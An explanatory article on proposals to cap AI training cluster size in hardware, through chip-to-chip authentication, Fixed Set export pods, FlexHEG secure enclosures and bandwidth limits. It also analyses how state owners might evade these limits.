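# Limiting the size of AI clusters through chip-to-chip authentication and bandwidth caps

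## Why large-scale training depends on fast links between chips

A cluster-size limit is a technical restriction on how many AI chips can work together on one task. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100) that constantly exchange data. Researchers in AI governance have therefore proposed limiting how many other chips each chip can communicate with at high speed, so that its owner cannot use it in a very large training run. In some designs, chips would check each other's identity before exchanging data. Others would cap the bandwidth, the amount of data per second, out of a group of chips (a "pod"). The restriction could be built into the chips or the network equipment around them.

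*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes limits that would hold back high-risk training but still allow smaller training jobs and inference, the everyday running of a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a treaty under which a country would show inspectors that a data center is not secretly training a large model, without revealing its code or data. The adversary in that case is a state that owns the chips, keeps them in its own buildings and can pay engineers to take them apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) also calls for verification that works against states determined to hide violations, and it uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of chips running for several months.

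### One training step on many chips

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights slightly in each of many steps. A step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the layers and the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one). Software compares the predictions with the real text, then runs the backward pass, working back through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. This produces the gradients, one proposed change per weight. Chips that processed different text combine their gradients and update the weights before the next step starts.

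No single chip can train a large model. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the memory needed to train Llama 405B, Meta's 2024 model, at roughly 12,865 GB, while an H100 chip has 80 GB. Engineers can reduce the total, but the model must still be spread over many chips, and finishing in months instead of centuries takes thousands more. Engineers divide the work in four main ways, each of which sends different data between chips. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through the quantities for a small model with 128 million weights.

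Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. The copies must combine their gradients once per step. Each weight has one gradient value, so the message is about as large as the model, or 256 MB in the small example and 810 GB for Llama 405B at two bytes per value. In the usual method, the chips pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. With p chips and a gradient of M bytes, each chip sends 2M(p − 1)/p bytes, which is never more than 2M however many chips join. Adding copies therefore barely increases the amount each chip must send, which helps developers scale up and makes cluster size harder to limit.

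Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers among groups of chips. The group handling the early layers passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next group, and gradients for those activations come back. The amount of data sent depends on how much text is in the batch and how wide the model is, not on the total number of weights. In the small example, it is about 50 MB in each direction per batch. The difficulty is that each group sits idle until its input arrives. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) identifies this idle time as the problem that slow links between regions cause.

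Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a single layer. It is by far the most demanding of the four types of parallelism, because the chips have to merge partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For eight chips, Avesani and colleagues report one 50 MB exchange every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. That is about 33 GB per second, for a model about 3,000 times smaller than Llama 405B.

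Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's activations must travel to the chosen experts and back. In the same small example, each chip sends 175 MB per layer for each batch. NVIDIA reports that this traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimization.

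Large training runs combine these methods. Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest, and run pipeline and data parallelism across the wider network. So the traffic that a bandwidth limit between pods has to block is mostly gradients and activations.

Avesani and colleagues ran data-parallel training on seven GPUs joined by slow links of 10 Gb/s (1.25 GB/s). Together, the GPUs trained only 4.7 times as fast as one, and exchanging gradients took about a quarter of every step. The model was tiny and the network old by data-center standards, so the exact figures do not carry over to a modern cluster. But the share of time lost rose with the number of GPUs, and that trend also applies to modern clusters.

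### From the rack to the internet

Network makers measure bandwidth in bits per second and chip makers in bytes per second, which often causes confusion. A byte is eight bits. NVIDIA's published figures for NVLink, its connection between GPUs in a server or rack, are 900, 1,800 and 3,600 GB/s per GPU for the last three generations. These figures add both directions together, so the table halves them to make every number refer to one direction.

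| Level | What it joins | Bandwidth in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Server or rack (NVLink) | 8 or 72 GPUs | 450 GB/s (H100), 900 GB/s (Blackwell), 1,800 GB/s (Rubin), per GPU |
| Data-center training network | Tens of thousands of GPUs | 50 GB/s (H100), 100 GB/s (Meta's Blackwell cluster), 200 GB/s (Rubin), per GPU |
| Ordinary internet line of 1 Gb/s | Any two sites | 0.125 GB/s, shared by all chips at the site |

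*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026), which describes a Meta installation of 83,000 GPUs, is the source of the Blackwell figure for the training network. The Rubin figure is the 1.6 Tb/s per GPU given in WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. In all three generations, each GPU has nine times as much bandwidth within its rack as across the data center.

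The fastest links connect small groups of chips, because copper cable carries the newest signals only about one meter, according to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026). This effectively confines an electrically linked group to a single rack of 72 to 144 GPUs, though optical links would loosen that limit. But distance alone does not prevent fast links between training sites. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) mentions dedicated connections between sites with a combined bandwidth that may reach petabytes per second, so two buildings count as separate clusters only if the link between them is slow.

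Suppose a pod of 128 H100s must send out the 810 GB gradient of Llama 405B. Over the normal training network, with 50 GB/s for each chip, this takes about an eighth of a second. Over a single 1 Gb/s line, it takes 1.8 hours. Since a training step lasts only seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

Inference avoids most of this communication. It has no backward pass and no gradients, so separate copies of a model don't need to communicate once each has received its share of requests, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains. Only text enters and leaves a pod, and it takes up little data. Llama 405B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Between two layers, the same token is represented by 16,384 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes, roughly 15,000 times as much. A low-bandwidth connection can therefore carry questions and answers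 but is too slow for a training run, which is the technical basis for every bandwidth cap.

Training traffic comes in bursts, with almost none while the chips calculate, so whoever writes a cap has to specify the period over which traffic is averaged. Servers can also send data outside the training network. The Meta cluster has a general-purpose network with 25 GB/s per GPU, half of what an H100 gets for training. A cap on the training network alone would leave the general-purpose one unrestricted.

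### How a chip can recognize its partners

One option is to cap all outside traffic. Another is for the chip to check which device is at the other end of the link, which requires three standard computer security mechanisms.

The chip needs an identity that nobody can copy. In public-key cryptography, a device holds a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key that anyone may know. A partner sends a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the partner checks the signature against the public key. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless. The manufacturer can vouch for the public key by signing it at the factory.

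That identity does little good if the owner can rewrite the software that uses it. A root of trust is a small component, usually fixed in the hardware, that the rest of the chip's security depends on. It checks at start-up whether anyone has altered the firmware, and if so, it can stop the chip from running.

Attestation lets the chip prove to someone else what it is running. A protected part of the chip measures the running code, for instance by computing a fingerprint of the firmware, and signs the result with the private key. The partner compares the fingerprint with a list of approved fingerprints.

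With these in place, a chip could require a valid signature and an approved fingerprint before opening a fast link. Some designs, such as the Fixed Set, lock chips into one group in advance. Others let a chip accept new partners up to a limit that an authority can change. One check at the start is not enough, since an owner could swap the cable afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves the chip, so that only partners with the right key can read it. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its connection to the server's main processor, and they expect that links between GPUs would need the same.

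Chip authentication works only if the private key stays secret. An owner who extracts the key can make any device pass for an approved chip, and the owner in this case is a state with a laboratory where it could attempt the extraction.

### Chips, bandwidth and total computation

A rule can limit the number of chips in a cluster, the bandwidth between clusters, or the total computation used to train a model. Policy has mostly targeted total computation, the number of arithmetic operations in a whole training run, as a rough proxy for how capable and risky the model will be. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical treaty regulates total computation, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. Restrictions on links directly limit only the number of chips in a cluster and the bandwidth between clusters.

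An H100 can perform close to 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and large runs achieve about 40% of that peak. A pod of 128 H100s therefore performs roughly 5 × 10^16 operations per second. The table assumes the same 40% at every cluster size, which slightly overstates the throughput of the largest clusters.

| Total computation | 128 H100s | 16,384 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
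|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 230 days | 2 days | 7 hours |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 405B) | 24 years | 68 days | 11 days |
| 10^26 | 62 years | 6 months | 1 month |
| 5 × 10^26 | over 300 years | 2.4 years | 5 months |

A limit on chips per pod therefore limits the speed of training. It puts 5 × 10^26 operations out of reach for a single pod, but an owner willing to wait eight months can reach 10^24, and the link restrictions won't stop the run there. To turn a chip limit into a limit on total computation, a regulator also has to assume how long a developer will wait or how long the chips will last.

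The assumption also becomes less accurate as chips improve. Ardestani and colleagues report that the newer GB200 does twice as much work per watt as the H100, and it can draw 1,200 watts where the H100 draws 700. Each chip can therefore do more than three times the work, and a pod of 128 would reach 10^24 operations in a little over two months. A limit on the number of chips allows more computation with each generation unless the limit is lowered.

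The larger weakness of limiting pod size is that a state can train one model across many pods. A thousand pods of 128 chips contain 128,000 chips, and if the pods can pool their gradients fast enough, a training run that would take one pod 300 years would take about four months. Limiting the size of each pod therefore achieves almost nothing unless the links between pods are also too slow for training. The bandwidth limit this requires depends on the training method, and it is lower for low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, in which copies of a model rarely exchange updates.

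O'Gara and colleagues point out an easier way around the limit. Data parallelism only requires pods to exchange averaged gradients, so a few chips with broken protections could relay the gradients for all the rest. The owner would not have to tamper with the thousands of other chips.

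## The Fixed Set proposal: chips locked into one group

The Fixed Set began as a way to sell AI chips abroad. The United States requires a license to export its most powerful accelerators to China and many other countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The Commerce Department tightened these rules in October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its Bureau of Industry and Security also asked industry to design chips that a customer could not combine in large numbers to train powerful models. The department could exempt such chips from entries 3A090 and 4A090 of its control list, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them.

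In the request's example, a company would sell up to 256 accelerators as one product, together with their network cards and host processors (the ordinary CPUs that run each server). The chips could exchange data at high speed inside the product, but traffic across its boundary could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction.

Limiting one direction is enough to obstruct training across several pods, because each pod has to send its own gradients and receive those of the others. At 1 GB/s, the 810 GB gradient of Llama 405B takes 13.5 minutes to leave the pod. On a normal training network, 256 H100s would have a combined 12,800 GB/s. A pod of that size working alone needs about four months for 10^24 operations and 31 years for 10^26.

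Three months later, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organization, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), whose subtitle repeats the wording of the request. Its abstract, as it appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions two mechanisms for limiting how customers use US-designed chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes both. Under offline licensing, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its license runs out. Under the Fixed Set, a chip has high bandwidth to selected partners in its own pod and restricted bandwidth to everything else.

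The government gave 256 chips and 1 GB/s as an illustration. In 2025, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues still listed the right pod size and outside bandwidth as open questions.

In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes looser export limits for chips with approved security features. Under the rules then in force, a firm in a partly restricted country could buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without an export license. Burga would cut this to 200 for buyers in less trusted countries, but keep the old limit for chips with the approved features. One such feature is selling chips in fixed sets. A buyer could then have six full pods of 256 chips, provided the pods remained separate. Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the protections.

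### The information a chip needs

Each chip in a Fixed Set needs an identity and a list of permitted partners to enforce the limit. In the government's example, the identity is a private key inside a tamper-proof root of trust. The supplier would choose the partners in advance and store their public keys where the owner cannot rewrite them. A link would open at full speed only if the device at the other end answered a challenge with a signature that matched a key on the list. The chip could detect a later swap by encrypting its traffic or by repeating the challenge at random moments, though O'Gara and colleagues consider random challenges less secure.

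The chip also needs to meter the data it sends over every other connection. This is harder if the limit applies to the whole pod, because a chip can count the bytes it sends but not the bytes the other 255 send. A designer could give each chip an equal share of the limit, which is about 4 MB/s for a 256-chip pod limited to 1 GB/s, or force all outside traffic through one gateway that counts it.

O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip, besides checking its own firmware, test for additional chips in the pod and stop working if it finds any. Someone would have to decide which changes to the pod should trigger a shutdown, because replacing a broken chip looks much like an attack, and a false alarm could disable hardware worth millions of dollars.

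None of these checks reveals how large the cluster is. A GPU exchanges signals with the devices on its own links. The host processor can list the equipment plugged into its server but may have no information about the rest of the network. Network cards and switches receive information only about directly connected devices. A message addressed to another server looks the same whether that server belongs to a cluster of 200 chips or 20,000.

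Cluster-management software does have information about the whole cluster, because operators need it to run the machines. But the software runs on the owner's equipment, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it without leaving cheap ways to tamper. Data centers also differ in their network layouts and buy equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools.

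The Fixed Set avoids this problem by using a closed list. If every chip in the pod accepts connections only from the other members, the group cannot grow, and no chip has to count the chips in the cluster. Limiting only the number of partners per chip would not cap the cluster's size. In the ring method of combining gradients, each chip exchanges data with only two neighbors, so a limit of two partners would still permit a ring of 100,000 chips.

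A closed list is hard to correct after the chips are sold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, prefers bandwidth limits that the exporter can update, so that one choice does not bind a whole generation of hardware. The adjustable cap takes a similar approach. But if an authority can change the limit remotely, an attacker could try to forge an update, and the Fixed Set in its simplest form has no update channel to attack.

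### Traffic through the host processor

A GPU usually has two kinds of connection. Links such as NVLink lead to other GPUs, and PCIe leads to the host processor and the rest of the server. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data can leave over PCIe, pass through the processor and reach GPUs in another pod without crossing a restricted link. The chip cannot simply close this route, because it also carries training text and users' questions in, and answers and saved copies of the model out. When a GPU sends a block of data over PCIe, it cannot detect whether the block will end up on a disk or in another pod.

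O'Gara and colleagues expect the detour to reduce performance but do not estimate by how much. In Meta's cluster, each GPU's share of the general-purpose network is 25 GB/s, which is 25 times what the 256-chip example allows for an entire pod. A design that restricted only the direct links between GPUs would therefore stop very little.

They suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection. This would cause the most slowdown where chips exchange many small messages and wait for each one, as in tensor parallelism. Gradients travel between pods in very large transfers, so an extra millisecond at the start hardly matters unless the chip also limits how many pieces can be in transit at once. The delay would also slow legitimate traffic.

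A cap on PCIe bandwidth would be more direct. So would putting the host processors and network cards inside the locked set, as in the government's example. But each of those parts would then need its own key and its own protection against tampering, and they may come from several companies. O'Gara and colleagues also leave open how to identify such a mixture of devices securely.

### Why a few broken chips are enough

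Even with every indirect route closed, an owner could still compromise one chip in each pod and use it to relay gradients to the other pods. This is far cheaper than compromising every chip. For example, 100,000 H100s in pods of 256 would form 391 pods and cost $2.5 billion at Burga's price of about $25,000 per chip. If removing the protections from a chip costs as much as the chip itself, compromising every chip would cost another $2.5 billion, while compromising one per pod would cost less than $10 million, or 0.4% of the price of the hardware.

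One bridge per pod would be slow, taking 16 seconds in every training step to send the Llama 405B gradient over an H100's normal 50 GB/s network connection. Eight bridges per pod would take two seconds and cost about $78 million in total, still only 3% of the hardware cost. The $25,000 for tampering with each chip is an assumption, but at any fixed cost per chip, breaking eight chips in each pod costs one thirty-second as much as breaking all of them.

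This advantage matters most when good physical protection makes each chip expensive to break. If an owner finds a software flaw that works cheaply on every chip, the owner can defeat the limit without bridges. Smaller pods reduce the advantage. Halving the pod size doubles the number of bridges, and in a pod of eight the owner would have to break every chip to get the same bandwidth. But small pods are less useful to honest buyers.

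Offline licensing does not have this weakness. An owner who defeats the license on one chip gets only one working chip, so evasion takes more work as the cluster grows.

Burga tries to write this principle into a certification standard. An approved chip should be costly to tamper with, for example because the cost rises in proportion to the number of items tampered with. A Fixed Set pod could pass that test and still fail in practice, since an owner who removes the protections from 3% of the chips can use all of them together. It would be better to compare the cost with the number of chips the owner can then use together.

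### Encryption and inspections

The encryption that O'Gara and colleagues recommend would keep unlisted devices out and make it harder for outsiders to steal a model's weights, but it would not stop a bridge, because a compromised member of the pod already holds the keys to read the gradients its partners send.

Some of the necessary hardware exists. Documentation from Intel (2026) lists joint attestation of several GPUs for both the H100 and the newer B200. Ansari, relying on earlier work, reports that the security features on current GPUs do not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, but this is out of date. In one of NVIDIA's modes for H100 and H200 servers, attestation covers eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. A small Fixed Set would need something very similar to confirm its membership. NVIDIA left the NVLink connections unencrypted in this mode to improve performance,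 so encrypting the fastest links evidently slows them enough to matter to customers.

These products are also designed to stop weaker attackers than the Fixed Set would face. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warns that companies do not usually design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and under the Fixed Set that attacker is the owner. Ansari recounts how attackers repeatedly broke a similar technology, SGX, Intel's protected area for code and data inside its processors, by exploiting leaked signals and deliberately causing errors. Even if the Fixed Set resisted most such attacks, it could still fail, because a few hundred or a few thousand successes would be enough to defeat it.

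Inspections are more promising. CNAS suggests checking chips from time to time and making them tamper-evident, so that an attempt to open one leaves a permanent mark. Ansari, by analogy with nuclear inspections, also recommends this standard instead of hardware that nobody can break.

Suppose inspectors pick chips at random from the 100,000, and every compromised chip shows damage. By a rough calculation, they must examine about 590 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one compromised chip if each pod has one bridge, or 73 if each pod has eight. Either number is manageable if the inspectors can choose any chip in the building. A treaty could give them that right, but Kulp and colleagues designed the Fixed Set for exports, and an exporter normally has no such access to a customer's data center in another country.

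### How close the design is to production

The report by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It lists some basic unsolved problems, such as how to prove remotely that a pod is intact and how to change the pod's membership when hardware breaks, but it does not rate the Fixed Set itself.

Ansari's grades run from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Chip-level restrictions on networking are graded "speculative", meaning a concept without a clear path to implementation. Metering computation on the chip, also an ambitious idea, is graded one level higher, at "requires R&D". Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

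"Speculative" is a fair description of the complete design. According to Ansari, no existing chip enforces the bandwidth restriction, and nobody has worked out what limit would stop the largest training runs while leaving enough bandwidth for legitimate high-performance computing. The word seems too harsh for the identity check, since customers can already attest eight GPUs and their switches as a group.

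The schedule is another obstacle. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security for on-chip controls in general. Ansari cites a further four years for chips with such controls to become widespread. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2035.

Ansari rates limits outside the chip more favorably, as "near-term". Scher and Thiergart adapted the Fixed Set in this way for their treaty, so that the data center itself would have fast connections within each pod and very slow ones between pods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise expects modest early benefits from such infrastructure limits, but doubts that they will last as training methods come to need less bandwidth. These limits do not require a new generation of accelerators, but they depend on cables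 and switches that the owner can replace overnight, so inspectors would have to keep checking the network as well as the chips.

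## The FlexHEG proposal: chips that authenticate each other before forming a cluster

With a Fixed Set, the supplier chooses each chip's partners before the sale. A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, would let the owner choose them afterwards, provided the group stayed below a size limit. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency came up with the concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed it into a hardware design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

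Each accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small secure processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the secure processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. Battery-powered sensors would detect a break-in, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a wire mesh in the enclosure's walls. If someone cut the mesh, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator, perhaps by blowing microscopic fuses across the chip.

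In this arrangement, data leaving over PCIe passes through the same secure processor as data leaving over NVLink, so one limit can cover both. Data therefore can't avoid the limit by going through the host processor, as it can in the Fixed Set.

The enclosure is harder to get right. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. These enclosures are also designed for small security processors, whereas one for an AI chip must let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape without leaving an opening for tools.

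### A limit on the speed of the whole cluster

FlexHEG devices could enforce many kinds of rules, such as a limit on the total computation in a training run. Most of these rules require the developer to describe the work in a form that the secure processor can check. Petrie and colleagues proposed exempting any chip in a sufficiently small cluster so that small users wouldn't have to do this.

By default, a chip would exchange data with other chips only at very low bandwidth. To form a cluster, an owner would send a request to a set of chips. The chips' secure processors would confirm that every chip had the same list of members and that the members' combined speed, in operations per second, was below a ceiling. Fast links would then open between the members, while traffic to everything else stayed slow.

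O'Gara and colleagues, who include Petrie, describe a similar design as an "adjustable cap". Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of its partners, and accepts only a limited number of them, which only an authority can change. A ring of 100,000 chips could satisfy that limit because each chip has only two partners, but it could not satisfy the FlexHEG rule, which requires every chip to approve the complete list of members.

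Capping total speed instead of the number of chips also keeps the limit from loosening as chips get faster. Suppose the ceiling is 1.28 × 10^17 operations per second, equal to 128 H100s at about 10^15 each. An owner starts with 100 H100s, which total 1.00 × 10^17, and then adds newer chips that are 3.4 times as fast. Eight of these bring the total to 1.272 × 10^17. A ninth would bring it to 1.306 × 10^17, so the secure processors block a fast link to it. Another H100 would also exceed the ceiling, so the cluster stops at 108 chips.

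With only the newer chips, it would have stopped at 37. In either case, training with 10^24 operations would take almost eight months, compared with a little over two months for 128 of the newer chips.

The rule would have to specify the numerical precision at which it measures speed. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about twice its speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the ceiling counted only 16-bit operations, a developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could perform up to twice as many operations per second on the same cluster.

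Petrie and colleagues would base the ceiling on the amount of training computation that regulators consider dangerous, but they do not propose a figure. The ceiling would be low enough that nobody could feasibly reach that amount by combining many exempt clusters. Setting it requires estimating how much the slow links between clusters would delay training. They also recommend a safety margin, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Alternatively, a regulator could set the ceiling at the size of cluster that anyone can already build from unrestricted chips.

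### Traffic that may leave the cluster

The FlexHEG proposal suggests averaging the limit on outside traffic over several days. An owner could then load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results quickly at the end, but could not keep up a high rate in between.

The FlexHEG proposal gives no figure for this limit either. At the 1 GB/s of the US government's Fixed Set example, a limit averaged over three days would allow 259 TB in that time, enough to send the 810 GB gradient of Llama 405B 320 times. The owner could send each gradient over the normal training network in less than a second, then let the chips calculate for 13.5 minutes before sending the next. A constant limit of 1 GB/s would allow the same number of gradients, but each would take 13.5 minutes to send. Averaging therefore removes most of the waiting for a developer whose training method can work with infrequent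 updates.

Two kinds of traffic would be exempt. The first is data encrypted so that only the same cluster can decrypt it, which allows fast backups to outside storage. The second is traffic from work that a regulator has approved and signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that permanent approvals of this kind are risky because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release.

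The size limit also works only if the parts of a large AI system need to communicate quickly. The 2024 report gives mixture-of-experts models as a counterexample because their experts exchange little data, but this is wrong for the usual kind, whose experts exchange data at every layer. The counterexample holds only for systems whose parts a developer trains separately and joins afterwards.

### Seven steps to an encrypted cluster

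Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of FlexHEG devices could set up encrypted links:

1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others, with a unique ID for each device.
2. Each secure processor reads this plan and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the request or from a table stored on the device.
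4. It generates a random session key for encrypting its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it.
6. Each recipient recovers the session key with its own private key, and can also check that the sender has approval.
7. Each recipient loads the session keys into its decryption hardware, and the fast exchange can start.

The protocol uses public-key cryptography only to deliver the session keys, because it is too slow for the training data. The chips encrypt the data with AES-GCM, a standard method in which sender and recipient use the same key. Most of the AES calculation does not depend on the data, so the hardware can do it in advance and add almost no delay.

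Some data-center switches add up the gradients that pass through them. These switches would also have to be FlexHEG devices, because they must decrypt the gradients to add them.

The choice in step 3 determines how much an authority learns. With central approval, the authority sees which chips are in every cluster before work begins and can attach a time or bandwidth limit to its permission. It can also detect when the same chip appears in two clusters. Central approval also saves the devices some public-key calculations in very large clusters.

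The drawback is that no cluster can start without the authority's approval. Intel's existing service for checking GPUs depends in a similar way on an NVIDIA service, and when that is unavailable, the customer gets no certificate. A state would have to consider that the authority might deliberately refuse approval, as well as the risk of outages. Central approval also conflicts with one of the main promises of the 2024 report, that FlexHEG chips could work in a building with no outside connection.

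Local lookup is consistent with that promise and keeps the owner's plans private. But someone has to supply the table of public keys and keep it current, or new chips cannot join and chips with stolen keys are still accepted. The manufacturer would normally do this. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factories publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

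### Why a chip without the key is useless

Encryption lets the devices enforce membership without controlling the cables. An owner can plug an extra chip into the network and copy every message to it, but without the session keys, the data looks random to that chip. The chip also can't send messages that the members will accept, because AES-GCM attaches a short code to each message that only someone with the key can compute, and the members discard messages with the wrong code.

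No single device has information about the whole network, and none needs it, because each secure processor controls which devices can read its data.

To enforce a size limit, the seven steps need two additions. The first is the comparison of membership lists that the 2024 rule requires. Without it, an owner using local lookup could give chips 1 to 127 one list and chips 129 to 255 another, with chip 128 on both. Each list would contain 128 chips and pass the test, but chip 128 could relay gradients between the two groups at full speed. To prevent this, each secure processor could send a signed fingerprint of its list with its session key, and recipients could reject any fingerprint that didn't match their own.

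The other addition is that a FlexHEG device would have to erase its accelerator's memory before joining a new cluster. Otherwise, chips could carry data between clusters. Eleven H100s have 880 GB of memory, enough to hold the Llama 405B gradient. If they could leave one cluster and join another within a minute, they would move the gradient as fast as a 13.5 GB/s link. The Fixed Set does not have this weakness, because its group of chips never changes. Petrie and Aarne already require memory to be erased in a separate scheme for counting operations, which begins by switching each accelerator off and on again to clear its data.

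### One broken member

In the protocol, each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients. This suits AI training, where a chip often sends the same data to many others and can encrypt it once for all of them. However, every recipient can also use that key to read and forge the sender's messages.

If all 128 chips in a cluster send data to one another, each holds the keys of the other 127. An attacker who extracts the keys from one chip can read everything the other 127 send over the encrypted links and impersonate any of them. The damage is smaller if fewer chips communicate directly. In a ring where data travels one way, for example, each chip holds only one other chip's key.

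A separate key for every pair would prevent the impersonation, but a cluster of 128 would need 8,128 keys, and a sender would have to encrypt the same data separately for each recipient. Petrie and Aarne suggest instead that each sender periodically use its private key to sign a fingerprint of what it has sent. The attacker does not have that private key, so a forged message would not match the next signature.

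Under either remedy, a broken chip can still act as a bridge to other clusters, as in the Fixed Set. The exemption for backups could make this easier. If every member holds the backup key, an attacker who extracts it can send gradients out at full speed disguised as a backup, decrypt them elsewhere, and bring other clusters' gradients back in the same way. A safer design would apply the ordinary bandwidth limit to backups, or at least make restoring them slow.

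### The cost of encrypting everything

Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's computing capacity that encryption would need. They assume that AES-GCM takes about 75 simple operations per byte, 50 to encrypt and 25 to authenticate. They multiply this by the bandwidth and divide by the chip's 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of H100 capacity |
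|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.8 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.3 × 10^14 | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11%, but their stated result of 0.5% is correct for the 128 GB/s they use elsewhere. The NVLink figure counts both directions because a chip has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives.

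A cluster-size limit does not require memory encryption, the most expensive item, because the memory is inside the enclosure with the accelerator. Only the links need encryption, at a total of about 4%.

These percentages show how much computation encryption would require, not how much it would slow training. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second only in circuits built for multiplying matrices, which cannot run AES efficiently. A manufacturer would instead add dedicated encryption circuits, which would mainly require extra chip area and power. Network cards already encrypt up to 100 GB/s with such circuits, but NVLink on an H100 carries nine times as much.

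Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with strong political support. If encryption added 4% to the price of a chip, it would exceed the 1–2% limit even without the cost of the enclosure. Random challenges, the less secure alternative to encryption, would cost much less.

### What current accelerators can already prove

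H100 and B200 GPUs already support attestation, which provides much of the identity check. According to Intel's documentation from June 2026, each GPU's signed report includes a unique device number and shows whether the GPU started securely and whether debugging is off. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the response includes one overall pass or fail result.

Encryption between GPUs is less advanced than encryption between a GPU and the host processor. The H100's eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA had suggested Blackwell chips might encrypt it but had not published details.

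Encrypting every link would not be enough to enforce a membership limit. The current reports help a customer decide whether to trust a machine with private data, and the owner can leave the feature off. FlexHEG would make the check compulsory and have the chips carry it out on one another. In Intel's example, the report does not list the GPUs' partners or the speed of their links. A cluster of 128 GPUs would take 16 separate requests, and the 16 answers would not show whether those GPUs belonged to the same cluster or whether other GPUs belonged to it too. The chips would also have to add up their speeds, refuse links above the ceiling and meter their outside traffic.

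Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG into all leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, chips without the limit would lose their importance between 2030 and 2034. A modified network card could arrive sooner, but it would not cover NVLink.

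### Who may change the cap

An adjustable cap can be trusted only if the process for adjusting it is trustworthy. Petrie and colleagues propose that the secure processor accept new firmware only with valid signatures from at least k of n authorized parties, for example seven out of ten. Petrie and Aarne add that the required number could depend on the change. Rewriting the whole system might require a large majority, while changing a setting such as the speed ceiling within an agreed range might require a smaller one.

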